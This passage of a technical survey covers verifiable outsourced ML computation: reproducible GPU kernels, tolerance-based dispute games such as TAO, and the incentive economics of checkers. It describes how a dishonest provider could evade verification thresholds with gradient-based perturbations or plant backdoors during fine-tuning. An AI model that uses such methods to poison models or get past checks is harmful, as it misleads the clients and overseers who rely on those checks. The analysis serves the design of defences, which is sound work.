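| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | T4, 16 GB | 218% | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (LoRA only) |

Their conclusion that RepOps performs much better on the larger Llama models than on DistilBERT holds for the 1-billion-weight model on the A100, but not on the T4, where that model did worse than DistilBERT. They attribute the gap between the GPUs to the T4's smaller memory and bandwidth. The 8-billion-weight model's inference overhead was also higher than DistilBERT's on either GPU.

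The paper's overhead figures for large matrix products are inconsistent. The introduction gives less than 30%, a later section gives 30% to 60%, and the benchmarks show about 35% on a T4 and 60% to 70% on an RTX 3090. The benchmark figures are the safest to use because they are for specific hardware.

RepOps also supports only 32-bit numbers, because fewer GPUs follow IEEE 754 for 16-bit ones. Developers commonly train and run large models in 16 bits, so a provider that switches to RepOps has to move twice as much data, and the table doesn't account for this.

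### Faster kernels with a fixed order

Newer work has reduced the slowdown from fixing the order. Thinking Machines used the same kernel settings for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers to the Feynman prompt were identical. Matrix products ran about 20% slower than with cuBLAS, and a test server took 42 seconds instead of 26 to answer 1,000 requests. Thinking Machines doesn't claim that the results match across GPU types or software versions.

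According to Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek has made its whole training system for DeepSeek-V4 deterministic and independent of batch size. The system replaces atomic adds in the backward pass by giving each group of GPU cores its own subtotal and adding the subtotals in a fixed order. DeepSeek reports that its deterministic matrix products are at least as fast as the usual ones in most major cases.

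Cooper and colleagues designed their ReproFuse kernels to produce matching results on different GPU types. The kernels avoid tensor cores and use the ordinary cores' combined multiply-and-add instruction, whose result the IEEE 754 standard specifies exactly. ReproFuse divides each long sum into segments based only on its length and adds the subtotals in order. It also skips the usual tuning, in which software tries many settings on the local GPU and keeps the fastest. When they ran this tuning on three GPUs, it chose the same settings for only three of nine matrix shapes.

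In seven test products, ReproFuse gave identical bits on all three GPUs. It ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, an earlier method that stores weights in 16 bits but computes in 32. In eleven of twelve combinations of model and test, the text was also identical on every GPU. In the twelfth, the answer to a single question differed because of an attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't control. (Attention is the operation by which a language model combines information from different tokens.)

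A dispute game compares hashes of intermediate results, so matching text isn't enough. On the A100 and the H100, the gap between the scores of the two most likely tokens matched exactly at only 9.6% of positions. If a provider on one of these GPUs posted false text and an honest challenger on the other disputed it, the game could easily end at a harmless difference in an attention operator. ReproFuse would need fixed kernels for the remaining operators before a dispute game could rely on it.

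A system could also check that kernels agree before a job starts. Yang and colleagues worked out the order in which cuBLAS adds numbers and reproduced its matrix products bit for bit on three recent NVIDIA systems. They also wrote a checker that compares two compiled kernels and approves them only if they are guaranteed to return the same bits. It sometimes rejects a pair that would agree, but this is safer than approving a pair that differs, which could cost an honest provider its bond.

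When several GPUs share a job, how they divide the work can affect whether the results match bit for bit. Cankaya got identical results from one, two and four GPUs when each held different layers of the model, because the GPUs only passed finished results along. Dividing the work within a layer means adding subtotals from different GPUs, as training clusters do with gradients. Thinking Machines notes that the newest NVIDIA network switches can add such subtotals deterministically, so repeated runs on one cluster agree. A challenger with fewer GPUs would still need to reproduce the cluster's order of addition, as Open-1B's software does.

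### Rounding from a higher precision

Srivastava and colleagues let each GPU add in its own order. The trainer computes every layer in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds the output to 32 bits. The GPUs' 64-bit results differ so little that they usually round to the same 32-bit number.

Rounding can fail to remove the difference between two machines' results when a value is close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers. If the machines were rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 on the trainer's GPU would become 2, but 2.5001 on the auditor's would become 3. In tests where both sides only rounded, their models still drifted apart during training.

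The trainer therefore keeps a log of its rounding, which the auditor uses when it repeats the run:

1. After each layer, in both the forward and the backward pass, the trainer rounds every output. It writes "down" or "up" in the log if the value was near a midpoint, and "ignore" otherwise.
2. The auditor computes the same layer in 64 bits and rounds its own values.
3. If the auditor rounded up where the log has "down", or the reverse, it changes its result to match.
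4. Both hash their 32-bit weights for the dispute game.

The trainer logs a rounding direction only if the value is further than a threshold from the number it rounds to. To see why, suppose the machines are rounding to whole numbers, and the trainer gets 2.0001 while the auditor gets 1.9999. Both round to 2, the trainer by going down and the auditor by going up. If the trainer logged "down" and the auditor followed it, the auditor would get 1. Srivastava and colleagues found a suitable threshold for each type of layer by comparing GPUs on random inputs. The threshold was 0.305 of the distance between neighbouring 32-bit numbers for convolutions (a common operation in image models), where the GPUs differed most, and 0.499 for normalization layers.

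Tests of the method covered training ResNet-50, an image classifier, and fine-tuning GPT-2. The trainer and the auditor finished with identical weights for every pairing of three types of GPU (A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti).

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding log per step, compressed | 96 MB | 20 MB |
| Time without rounding or logging | 24 s | 8 s |
| Time for the trainer | 28 s | 11 s |
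| Time for the auditor | 31 s | 13.5 s |

If the baseline run already used 64-bit arithmetic, these times don't include the slowdown from the extra precision, which is large on gaming GPUs such as the RTX 2080 Ti. Storage is also a problem, because the logs for the ResNet-50 run's roughly 78,000 steps would fill about 7.5 terabytes. The auditor needs almost none of this data, since it made only 20 to 25 corrections per step, but the trainer can't tell in advance which entries the auditor will need.

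Arun and colleagues object that the differences between GPUs are not guaranteed to stay within the extra bits. The thresholds come from tests on particular GPUs and layers, and a larger difference on a new GPU could make an honest auditor's hash differ from an honest trainer's. The referee would then rule against one of them. Fixing the order of operations avoids this problem as long as the processors follow the standard. Arun and colleagues also attribute the log size of 18 MB per step with stronger rounding to a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, but Srivastava and colleagues used the version with 117 million.

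The log also gives the trainer a little freedom. If a run has n values that the two GPUs would round differently, a trainer that knows the auditor's GPU can choose among 2ⁿ sets of rounding decisions and deliver the model it prefers. Srivastava and colleagues think this could not plant a chosen backdoor, since every such model comes from the correct data and settings. On average, the weights of models trained on different GPUs were 1.1 apart, compared with 133 for models trained on the data in a different order. But under the published rule, the auditor follows the log without checking that its own value is near a midpoint. A dishonest trainer could write "down" next to 2.9 and the auditor would accept 2, so the rule should include that check.

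### Recording how the provider rounded

Cankaya leaves the provider's kernels alone and asks it to record what determines their rounding. For inference without atomic adds, this takes five things:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights
- how the provider divided the model among its GPUs
- the software versions
- the batch size at each forward pass

With these fixed, repeated runs gave identical bits, even on different physical GPUs of the same model. The size of the batch affected the results, but the other customers' text in it never did. A challenger could therefore fill the rest of the batch with dummy text, without needing to see anyone else's prompts.

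Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. For blocks of a 4-billion-weight language model, it matched four types of NVIDIA GPU exactly. Cankaya built it for auditors who check random samples of a provider's work, but a referee without a GPU could use the same method to recompute a disputed operator. The provider would have to commit to the five items before running the job, because otherwise it could try several batch sizes and post the answer it preferred.

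This method doesn't yet cover the company's fine-tuning job, because Cankaya tested only inference and training also requires a backward pass. If a kernel in the backward pass uses atomic adds, recording the settings can't reproduce the order in which its threads finished.

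## Settling disputes when small numerical differences are allowed

Reproducible kernels slow the computation or tie both parties to particular hardware and software. TAO, a protocol by Yao and colleagues, instead lets every party use its ordinary kernels and accepts small differences between results, up to a tolerance threshold. This saves providers a lot of computing, but it invalidates the proof that the honest party wins, because the proof assumes that two answers are either equal or different.

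### Why "close enough" is harder than "equal"

Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and three honest machines get 1.00, 1.08 and 1.16 when computing the same value. The first machine agrees with the second and the second with the third, but the first and third differ by 0.16. A provider that posted 1.00 would therefore face a dispute from a challenger with the third machine but not from one with the second. Two honest challengers checking the same run can also find their first disagreement with the provider at different operators.

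A tolerance also makes the last step of the game harder. In the exact game, both parties enter the disputed operator with identical numbers, but with a tolerance their numbers may differ slightly. Suppose operator 1 should give 1.00 and a dishonest provider posts 1.08, which is within the tolerance. Operator 2 multiplies by 10, so the provider gets 10.8 and the challenger gets 10.0. This difference exceeds the tolerance, so the game stops at operator 2. If the referee recomputes operator 2 from the provider's input, it gets 10.8, and the honest challenger loses. If it starts from the challenger's input, it gets 10.0, and the provider loses, but so would an honest provider whose GPU had rounded operator 1's output to 1.08.

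The challenger could protect itself by restarting each operator from the provider's numbers. It would then also get 10.8 and find nothing to dispute, but the provider would have turned an error of 0.08 into one of 0.8 while staying within the tolerance at every operator. In a network with thousands of operators, a cheating provider can repeat this thousands of times and push every error in the direction it wants.

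Hashes are also less useful because they can't show that two results are close, so the parties have to compare the actual numbers. For a 1,000-token prompt and a model that keeps 4,096 four-byte numbers per token, one layer's output takes 16 megabytes, while a hash takes 32 bytes.

### Narrowing by error percentiles

TAO still uses hashes, but only to hold the provider to the numbers it hands over. Before any job, the model's owner publishes the Merkle roots of the weights and the graph, together with thresholds for every operator. Nobody can change the thresholds during a dispute. The game then runs as follows:

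1. The challenger reruns the model and opens a dispute if its output differs from the provider's by more than the threshold.
2. The provider cuts the graph into N consecutive slices. For each slice, it posts hashes of the tensors that enter and leave it, and Merkle proofs that its operators and weights match the published ones.
3. The challenger reruns the slices and names the first one whose output is outside the thresholds. It thereby accepts all earlier slices and the inputs to the one it names.
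4. They repeat this with the named slice until it contains a single operator.

To set the thresholds, Yao and colleagues ran each model with 50 inputs on four types of GPU (RTX 4090, RTX 6000, A100 and H100). For every operator, they compared the output tensors of each pair of GPUs entry by entry and recorded 22 percentiles of the differences, including the median and the maximum. The threshold at each percentile is the largest value across all GPU pairs and inputs, multiplied by three as a safety margin. The paper sets separate thresholds for absolute differences and for differences relative to the size of the entry.

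Here is an example with just two of the percentiles, in millionths:

| | Median difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Worst honest result in calibration | 2 | 10 |
| Threshold (three times as much) | 6 | 30 |
| Provider X | 4 | 25 |
| Provider Y | 10 | 10 |

Provider X passes. Provider Y fails because it has moved every entry by 10 millionths, which is well below the limit for the largest difference but above the limit for the median. If the only limit were on the largest difference, Provider Y would have passed. But the percentile limits don't restrict which entries differ, so a cheating provider can put its largest errors on the entries that affect the answer most.

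Calibration also determines how much a provider can cheat undetected, because one GPU type with unusual rounding raises the limits for everybody. *DiFR* checks text by replaying it on a trusted copy of the model. When both A100 and H200 GPUs were accepted as honest, its standard score could not reliably detect that a provider had raised a 30-billion-parameter model's temperature (which sets how random its choice of tokens is) from 1.0 to 1.1, though it could when the hardware and software matched. One honest software package differed from the reference about as much as a version that stored some intermediate results in 8 bits. Whoever sets the thresholds therefore can't rely on measurement alone and has to decide which differences are acceptable.

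### The final check

When only one operator is left in dispute, TAO uses the inputs that the provider committed to, and the challenger chooses whether to test the operator's output against a theoretical limit on rounding error or by a committee vote.

The theoretical limit for a sum of n numbers follows from the fact that each addition changes the result by at most a fraction u, which is 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) for 32-bit numbers. Adding the numbers one after another therefore gives

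|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ · (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|), with γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

Suppose we add 4,096 numbers, each 0.01 or −0.01. Their absolute values add up to 40.96, and multiplying that by γ, which is 0.000244, gives an error limit of about 0.01. If the positive and negative numbers nearly cancel and the exact sum is 0.04, the limit is a quarter of the result.

This limit assumes that all rounding errors have the same sign. If the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, most of them cancel, and γ shrinks to about 4u√(n − 1), which lowers the limit in the example to 0.0006. Yao and colleagues prefer this probabilistic limit, which holds for at least 99.93% of sums under these assumptions. But a product of two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices has 16.8 million entries, so about 11,000 of them could still exceed the limit.

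Another gap in the test is that the limit applies to the difference between a computed result and the exact one, but TAO compares the provider's result with a reference calculation, which has rounding errors of its own. If the exact sum is 10, the limit is 0.01, and the two machines get 10.009 and 9.992, both are within the limit but they are 0.017 apart. A strict guarantee for honest providers would need a limit twice as wide. In practice, neither gap is likely to hurt an honest provider, because the measured differences between GPUs were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits for the two language models tested.

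Only providers far outside the limit should fail this test, including those that commit crude fraud such as swapping the model. The provider must prove that its output differs from the reference calculation by no more than the limit, and the referee checks the proof. The published costs don't list the cost of producing the proof separately.

A dishonest provider can stay within the theoretical limit if it is careful, so the challenger can instead call a committee, which decides by majority vote. Each member reruns the operator on the committed inputs, compares its result with the provider's using the measured thresholds, and votes.

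### Attacks on the tolerance

Yao and colleagues tried to cheat their own protocol on ResNet-152 for image classification, BERT-large for text classification, and Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Their attacker knows the model, the input, the thresholds and how the game splits the graph, and can add small errors to the output of any operator. The attack succeeds if the model gives a wrong class or next token chosen by the attacker while every error stays within the allowed range.

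The attack works by gradients. It computes how each intermediate number affects the gap between the score of the model's top answer and that of the target, and shifts the numbers to close the gap. It then trims each shift to what the check allows and repeats. For each input, the researchers ranked the possible answers by how far they were behind the top one, divided them into fifths, and drew one target from each fifth. They attacked 500 inputs per model under the theoretical limits and 250 under the measured thresholds. The success rates, with their range over the five groups of targets, were:

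| Check | ResNet-152 | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilistic limit | 0% | 0% | 0.6% to 2.4% |
| Worst-case limit | 0% | 14.6% to 58.6% | 6.4% to 12.6% |

The worst-case limit is too loose for language models. Even the probabilistic limit let 38 of 2,500 attacks through for Qwen3-8B, which is the main reason for using the committee.

The result also held when the researchers loosened the measured thresholds by up to a factor of three. But the paper uses the same symbol for this factor and for the safety margin of three in its threshold rule, so the loosest setting is probably the rule itself, not thresholds three times looser than the rule.

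A more serious limitation is the choice of targets. In the easiest group for Qwen3-8B, failed attacks at the loosest setting moved the target 2.05 points closer to the top token on average, which was 11% of the gap, so the average gap must have been around 18 points. These scores are logarithmic, so a token 18 points behind is tens of millions of times less probable than the top one. A token 2 points behind is only about seven times less probable, and the second most likely token is often that close. If the attack can also move such a token by 2 points, it would often succeed. A provider could then steer a long answer at every word where the model has two plausible choices, although it could not force an absurd word.

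Yao and colleagues suggest fixing a rule for such near ties before the job, such as taking the token that comes first in alphabetical order. But the parties would still need a threshold for what counts as a near tie. If the threshold were 0.01, a gap between two tokens of 0.0099 on one GPU and 0.0101 on another could lead the GPUs to choose different tokens. Random sampling is easier to handle because the parties can commit to a public seed, as the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out.

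The researchers also argue that the computing for such an attack costs far more than the job pays. This would deter a provider that cheats to save money, but not one that wants to change a particular answer, such as a ruling on which a large payment depends.

Measured detection rates can depend heavily on who designs the attacks. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) offers another way around the problem with hashes. Once every 32 tokens, the provider sends a short code for the 128 largest numbers in the model's last layer. The verifier reruns the model and compares these numbers with its own, using fixed thresholds. In the paper's own tests, the method caught every changed model, prompt and number format. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival scheme, tested TOPLOC against other attacks and reported a detection rate of 82.59%. It attributes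 the misses to TOPLOC's fixed thresholds and to its checking only the last layer. TOPLOC's codes are short enough to replace hashes in a dispute game, but a cheat could still change everything outside the 128 largest numbers.

Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, found a much bigger gap between accidental and deliberate differences. His protocol reruns a language model and compares the meaning of the answers, so the differences don't come from rounding. The calibrated threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest reruns and rejected 104 of 105 answers to other questions. But fabricated answers to the same question passed in 27 of 29 trials, and more reruns did not help. A threshold drawn separately for each job, after the provider had committed to its answer, caught 19 of the 29, while the best fixed threshold that accepted every honest answer caught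 9. TAO's thresholds are public before the job starts, so a cheat can also design a result to fall within them.

### False alarms

Yao and colleagues ran the whole procedure on 1,000 honest inputs and found no false alarms. This is good but limited evidence, since the result is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. At that rate, a provider that answers a million requests would face about 3,000 unjustified disputes if someone checked every answer.

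The inputs also came from ordinary datasets, whereas customers can choose their own prompts. Ong and colleagues warn that customers might search for prompts that cause unusually large rounding errors, so that an honest provider fails the check. Such errors occur when large numbers nearly cancel. TAO would be open to the same attack, and the attacker could profit by acting as both customer and challenger, since the winner of a dispute receives part of the loser's bond. In the exact game, a strange prompt makes no difference, because honest machines agree on every input. False alarms matter wherever a failed check costs the provider money, as in *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trains a reasoning model on computers around the world, checks their work with TOPLOC and penalises providers for invalid batches.

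Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a new GPU or software version may also cause false alarms, by rounding differently enough to exceed the published thresholds. They propose to settle such cases through the dispute procedure and then update the thresholds, but the first honest provider to use a new GPU would still risk a false alarm.

TAO's tests also use only 32-bit arithmetic, while providers usually run large models in 16 bits. The typical difference between GPUs in those tests was between 0.000001 and 0.00001. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps about two or three significant decimal digits, so rounding one result can change it by up to 0.4%. Thresholds for 16-bit models would have to be much looser, so the attack results can't be assumed to hold for them. In TOPLOC's 16-bit tests, honest machines disagreed on the exponent (the part that sets a number's scale) for up to 28 of the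 128 numbers compared, and TOPLOC allows up to 38.

### What a tolerant dispute costs

TAO's main advantage is speed. With the settings that TAO requires, such as fixed seeds and NVIDIA's deterministic options, Qwen3-8B took 0.3% longer than without them. RepOps roughly doubled the running time of a model of similar size. The 0.3% covers only the provider's run, and the challenger still has to rerun the model to detect a wrong result.

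For a dispute that halves the graph in each round, the researchers report:

| | ResNet-152 | BERT-large | Stable Diffusion | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 11 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Challenger's computing, in forward passes | 0.51–1.05 | 0.50–1.06 | 0.39–1.24 | 0.46–1.00 |
| Gas | 1.98 million | 1.98 million | 2.07 million | 2.16 million |

Two million gas is 3% to 4% of a present-day Ethereum block, and slightly more than any dispute in Agatha used. The amount of computation the challenger does varies because some slices contain much heavier operators than others. Splitting into more parts reduced the number of rounds for BERT-large from 11 to about 3. Yao and colleagues recommend 8 to 12 parts.

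These measurements leave out network delays. In every round, the challenger needs the provider's actual tensors to compare with its own, so on a slow connection the transfers could take longer than the computing. Every challenger also needs access to the weights and the graph. This suits open models, but a company that keeps its weights secret would have to appoint trusted challengers.

### From one honest party to an honest majority

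In the exact game, one honest party is enough because the referee can recompute the last step and get the only right answer. This is also true in TAO for gross fraud, because checking the theoretical limit requires no committee vote. For subtle fraud, TAO requires both an honest challenger and an honest majority on the committee.

The chance of a dishonest majority depends on where the committee's members come from. If the protocol draws seven members at random from a large pool, dishonest members have a majority in 3.3% of committees when 20% of the pool is dishonest, and in 12.6% when 30% is. A larger committee would reduce the risk, but an attacker who can register many identities can increase its share of the pool.

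Honest members can also disagree because they use different GPUs. If the provider's result is close to a threshold, some may find it inside and others outside. Yao and colleagues therefore include in their analysis of payments one probability that the procedure misses a fraud and another that it convicts an honest provider, and they do not claim that the honest party always wins.

Committees also appear in systems that don't use a tolerance. *EigenAI* (2026) makes inference deterministic by requiring the verifier to use the same GPU architecture as the provider, but still lists majority voting weighted by deposits as its protection against colluding verifiers. TAO needs a vote because its referee can't decide on its own whether a small difference is honest. Cankaya's program for reproducing a GPU's rounding might remove this need, since the parties could use thresholds to find the disputed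 operator and the referee could then recompute it exactly.

### Could a tolerance work for training?

Yao and colleagues say that TAO extends naturally to training, with a search over steps and then over operators, as in Verde, but they tested only single forward passes through networks with fixed weights. In those passes, the differences between GPUs did not grow systematically from the first operator to the last. Ong and colleagues found that errors grew moderately over answers of 2,048 tokens, because each new token depends on stored results from earlier ones.

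Small numerical differences are a bigger problem in training, because each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced. A difference that grew by 1% per step would be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps.

A tolerance for training could still expose large frauds. In Srivastava and colleagues' tests, models trained on different GPUs ended up far closer together than models trained on the data in a different order. A tolerance might therefore catch a provider that stopped after step 600 of the company's 1,000 steps. It might miss a provider that swapped a few examples to plant a backdoor, because the swap could change the weights less than honest drift does. To find such a swap, the challenger would have to restart each step from the provider's checkpoint, so that drift from earlier steps does not count. The provider would then have to hand over 1,000 checkpoints of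 96 gigabytes each, or 96 terabytes, and the challenger would have to replay every step because its own run no longer helps to narrow the search.

The optimizer can also magnify a small allowed error. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each gradient by its recent typical size. In the first step, gradients of 0.0000001 and −0.0000001 therefore lead to almost full-sized updates in opposite directions. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the two resulting weights are about 0.00018 apart, roughly 900 times the difference between the gradients. A cheater who is allowed to change gradients by such small amounts could choose the direction in which these weights move, step after step. It is unknown whether this is enough to create a backdoor, because the attacks on TAO were only designed to change a single class or token.

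## Who checks? Honest parties, collusion and the verifier's dilemma

Whether a protocol compares exact bits or allows a tolerance, a false result stands unless a challenger reruns the job and disputes it.

Anyone may now challenge results on Base and Arbitrum, the two largest optimistic rollups, but few people have a reason to. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that posting or challenging a result on Arbitrum requires a bond of at least 3,600 ether, worth about $9.8 million. Challengers typically earn nothing when every posted result is correct.

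### One honest party in ten

Conway and colleagues use a short formula to show why needing only one honest party is a weak requirement. If each of m checkers (parties who could rerun the job) is independently dishonest with probability p, then all of them are dishonest with probability pᵐ, and at least one is honest with probability 1 − pᵐ. With ten checkers and p = 0.5, this is 1 − 1/1,024, or 99.9%. A majority vote among the same ten would be safe only 62% of the time, even if a five-five split counted as safe.

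The formula multiplies the probabilities, which is correct only if the checkers fail independently. If the ten checkers are accounts belonging to two companies, the chance that nobody is honest is 25%. If ten separate operators rent machines in the same data centre, and it has a 1% chance of being offline for the whole challenge window, the chance of failure is 1.1%. Adding checkers in that building can't bring it below 1%. A bug in software they all run would have the same effect.

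A provider can also bribe the checkers to let a false result through. It has to bribe all ten, whereas six would be enough to win a majority vote. Each bribe must at least match the reward the checker would get for exposing the fraud. If the reward is $50,000, bribing ten checkers costs at least $500,000, which is still worth paying for a fraud that brings in $1 million. A reward above $100,000 would make that fraud unprofitable. But this protection grows with the number of checkers only if they are separate parties. It is strongest when anybody may challenge, because the provider then doesn't know whom to bribe.

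Even checkers who don't know each other may all stay idle, because if rerunning a job isn't profitable for one of them, it probably isn't profitable for the others.

### Why checking doesn't pay

Loi Luu, Jason Teutsch and two colleagues described this problem, the verifier's dilemma, in 2015, two years before Teutsch co-wrote the TrueBit design. They wrote about Ethereum's miners, who at the time checked each other's blocks. According to Liu and Zeng's summary in *Games in Public Announcement* (2025), attackers could either waste the miners' computing power or get them to accept incorrect results.

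Conway and colleagues express the dilemma as a game between a provider and one checker, with five amounts of money:

- C is the cost of running the job.
- R is the checker's reward for exposing a fraud.
- L is the checker's loss if a fraud succeeds.
- S is the provider's bond.
- B is the provider's gain from a successful fraud.

| | Provider cheats | Provider is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Checker reruns the job | Checker R − C, provider −S | Checker −C, provider −C |
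| Checker does nothing | Checker −L, provider B | Checker 0, provider −C |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the provider is always honest, the checker saves C by doing nothing. If the checker does nothing, the provider gains by cheating. The checker then gains by rerunning the job, which makes honesty the provider's better choice. The only equilibrium is mixed. The provider cheats at random and the checker reruns the job at random, each with a probability that makes the other's two options equally good.

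Suppose the provider cheats with probability q. Rerunning the job brings the checker qR − C on average, and doing nothing brings −qL. These are equal when

q = C / (R + L)

Suppose the checker reruns the job with probability v. Cheating then brings the provider (1 − v)B − vS on average, and honesty brings −C. These are equal when

v = (B + C) / (B + S)

(The theorem in the opML paper has R + S in the second denominator, but its proof has the correct B + S. The misprinted version can give a probability above 1.)

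Suppose a job costs $10 to run, the provider's bond is $1,000, and a successful challenger receives half of it. The provider would gain $1,000 from a successful fraud. The checker is a stranger to the client, so L is zero. In equilibrium, the provider cheats on 2% of jobs and the checker reruns 50.5% of them. About half of the frauds succeed, so roughly one job in a hundred ends with a wrong result that nobody disputes. The checker breaks even, since it spends $10 on each rerun and wins $500 on one rerun in fifty.

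The checker earns money only by catching fraud. Conway and colleagues note that if the provider cheats slightly less often than in equilibrium, a rational checker therefore never checks. In the example, a provider that cheated in 1.9% of jobs would never lose its bond.

Raising the bond can let more wrong results go undisputed. If it doubles to $2,000 but the challenger still gets $500, the provider still cheats in 2% of jobs, because that rate depends only on the checker's costs and rewards. But the checker reruns only 34% of jobs, so the share of jobs with an undisputed wrong result rises from 1% to 1.3%. Giving the challenger the whole bond would avoid this, but a provider could then challenge itself under another name and get its money back. Rollups therefore usually destroy ("burn") part of the bond, which makes checking less profitable.

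### Larger bonds and more checkers

Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, study almost the same game for rollups. They also find no equilibrium in fixed choices, so rational players alone can never guarantee that every fraud meets a challenge. In their version, the challenger receives the whole bond, so R stands for both the bond and the reward, and the chance that a given result is false and nobody notices is

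C / (R + L) × R / (R + B)

In the paper's example, a check costs $1, the bond is $1 million, the checker's deposit is $100,000, and a cheater could steal the $1 billion in the rollup. The chance of failure is about one in 1.1 billion per result, so the expected loss per result is about 91 cents, slightly less than the cost of one check.

Cheaper checks and a larger deposit from the checker both lower the chance of failure. More money in the rollup also lowers it, because checkers then expect more attempts at fraud, but the expected loss still rises. Raising the bond steadily lowers the chance of failure only once the bond is above √(BL), which is $10 million in this example. Raising it from $1 million to $10 million would increase the chance of failure by about 8%, and the bond would have to exceed $100 million before the chance fell below its level at $1 million. *Incentive Schemes for (Optimistic)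 Rollup Validators*, the pair's summary of the work on Arbitrum's research forum, recommends a larger bond without mentioning this condition.

Mamageishvili and Felten also conclude that a rollup should have as few checkers as possible, plus some spares in case of outages. When more checkers share the reward, each checks less often. The chance that at least one of them checks stays the same, but the provider cheats more often. With twelve checkers instead of one, the chance that a result is false rises from 0.9 to 3.4 in a million. (Their example gives almost the same figure for the chance of failure, but that figure seems to leave out the one-in-a-thousand chance that nobody checks. Including it gives about 3.4 in a billion.) The formula 1 − pᵐ suggests the opposite conclusion because it holds p fixed, while here each checker's effort depends on how many others there are.

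Liu and Zeng conclude the opposite, that more checkers reduce the worst expected loss. The results probably differ because the two models use different penalties for idle checkers. In Liu and Zeng's model, an idle checker loses money only if somebody else exposes the fraud, which more checkers can make more likely, whereas in Mamageishvili and Felten's model, an idle checker loses most when nobody exposes it. The right number of checkers therefore depends on the penalty rules. Liu and Zeng also find equilibria in which some checkers never check.

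Letting anyone challenge doesn't necessarily help either. Mamageishvili and Felten show that if one checker has a deposit at risk and an outsider has none, the outsider never checks, because it would earn money only when the first checker missed a fraud. This result assumes that people act only for money. Landis (2023), in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups*, points out that frequent users of a rollup may check it to protect their own transactions, and that traders and application developers already need the data that a node provides.

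### Deliberate errors, attention tests and audits

TrueBit introduces deliberate errors and pays a jackpot to whoever finds them, so checkers have a reason to work even when every provider is honest. If one job in 1,000 contains such an error and a check costs $10, the jackpot has to exceed $10,000, or $100,000 if ten checkers are to share it. Either way, the system pays at least $10 per check on average, as much as hiring the checkers directly, but only those who did the work can claim the money.

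Landis sees two weaknesses in planting deliberate errors. Checkers may check only the results of providers known to plant them, such as the foundation behind the system, and somebody has to pay for the bonds these providers lose. An alternative is to hide rewards in correct results, where only a proper rerun would reveal them, but Landis doesn't say how to do this.

An attention challenge punishes checkers who do nothing. Felten proposed the idea for Arbitrum in 2019, and opML's version works as follows:

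1. The provider posts a hash of its own address and the result, and keeps the result itself secret for now.
2. Each checker reruns the job and hashes its own address with the result it got. If the hash falls below a set threshold, it has to respond on the blockchain.
3. The provider reveals the result, which anybody can dispute in the usual way.
4. If the result stands, the provider can accuse any checker that failed to respond or responded wrongly. The checker loses a deposit G, half of which goes to the provider. The contract burns the rest.

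A checker that hasn't run the job can't tell whether it has to respond. If the threshold requires a response with probability t, doing nothing costs the checker t·G on average. Running the job is therefore cheaper whenever t·G exceeds C, even if no provider ever cheats.

Conway and colleagues give an example in which a 1,000-token answer costs $0.001 to compute and a response on the blockchain costs $1. They set t to 0.1% and the deposit G to $1, and assume that locking up the deposit costs 0.1% of its value. The deposit and the occasional response then add $0.002 per checker to each request, twice the cost of computing the answer. Their theorem requires t·G to be larger than the computing cost C, but with these values the two are equal. A deposit of $1.10 would satisfy the condition and add another $0.0001 per checker to each request.

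The relative cost falls as jobs get larger, because the cost of the cheapest settings grows in proportion to the square root of C. For a $10 job, these settings would add about $0.20 per checker, or 2%.

The secret must also be hard to guess. If the result is only "yes" or "no", a lazy checker can hash both answers with the provider's address and see which one matches. The hash should therefore cover the final state of the whole computation, which nobody can guess without running it.

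The penalty makes checkers in a group do their work, but it gives nobody a reason to join the group. Under opML's payoffs, a checker that always works and never finds fraud loses C on every job. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore pay checkers for their responses, and calculate that such a scheme costs at least about C per checker per job.

*Looking for Attention* (Lee, 2025) describes a scheme in which a smart contract occasionally picks one checker at random and asks for the two hashes directly below the root that the provider posted. With ten checkers, each spending $600 a month on its node, and a penalty of about $500 for not answering, the contract has to run a test after only 0.28% of posted results. If a provider posts a result every ten minutes, each checker is tested about every 25 days. Lee shows that the scheme works even if a dishonest provider can prevent tests on its false results,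 because the threat of a test on honest results is enough to keep checkers working. But a checker can pass a test by getting the two hashes from someone else.

Random audits leave out the standing group of checkers. The client, or someone acting for it, rechecks a random share a of all jobs. In Landis's model, a provider gains z from a fraud that succeeds and loses its bond s if an audit exposes it. Cheating doesn't pay if

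a > z / (z + s)

A provider that saves $10 by not running a job and has a bond of $1,000 stays honest if the client audits 1% of its jobs. If the fraud is worth 24 times the bond, the client has to audit 96% of them. Landis, who was considering thefts from rollups, therefore expected audits to save little. Audits suit machine learning better when the provider's only motive is to save computing costs, but not when a particular answer is worth a lot of money.

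TAO's checks can miss fraud, so the audit rate or the penalty has to be higher. If a check misses half of all frauds, the client in the example has to audit 2% of jobs, or keep the rate at 1% and roughly double the bond. False alarms also cost honest providers money. At a 1% audit rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, the highest that TAO's tests don't rule out, an honest provider would lose an average of 3 cents per job.

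### Collusion and copied answers

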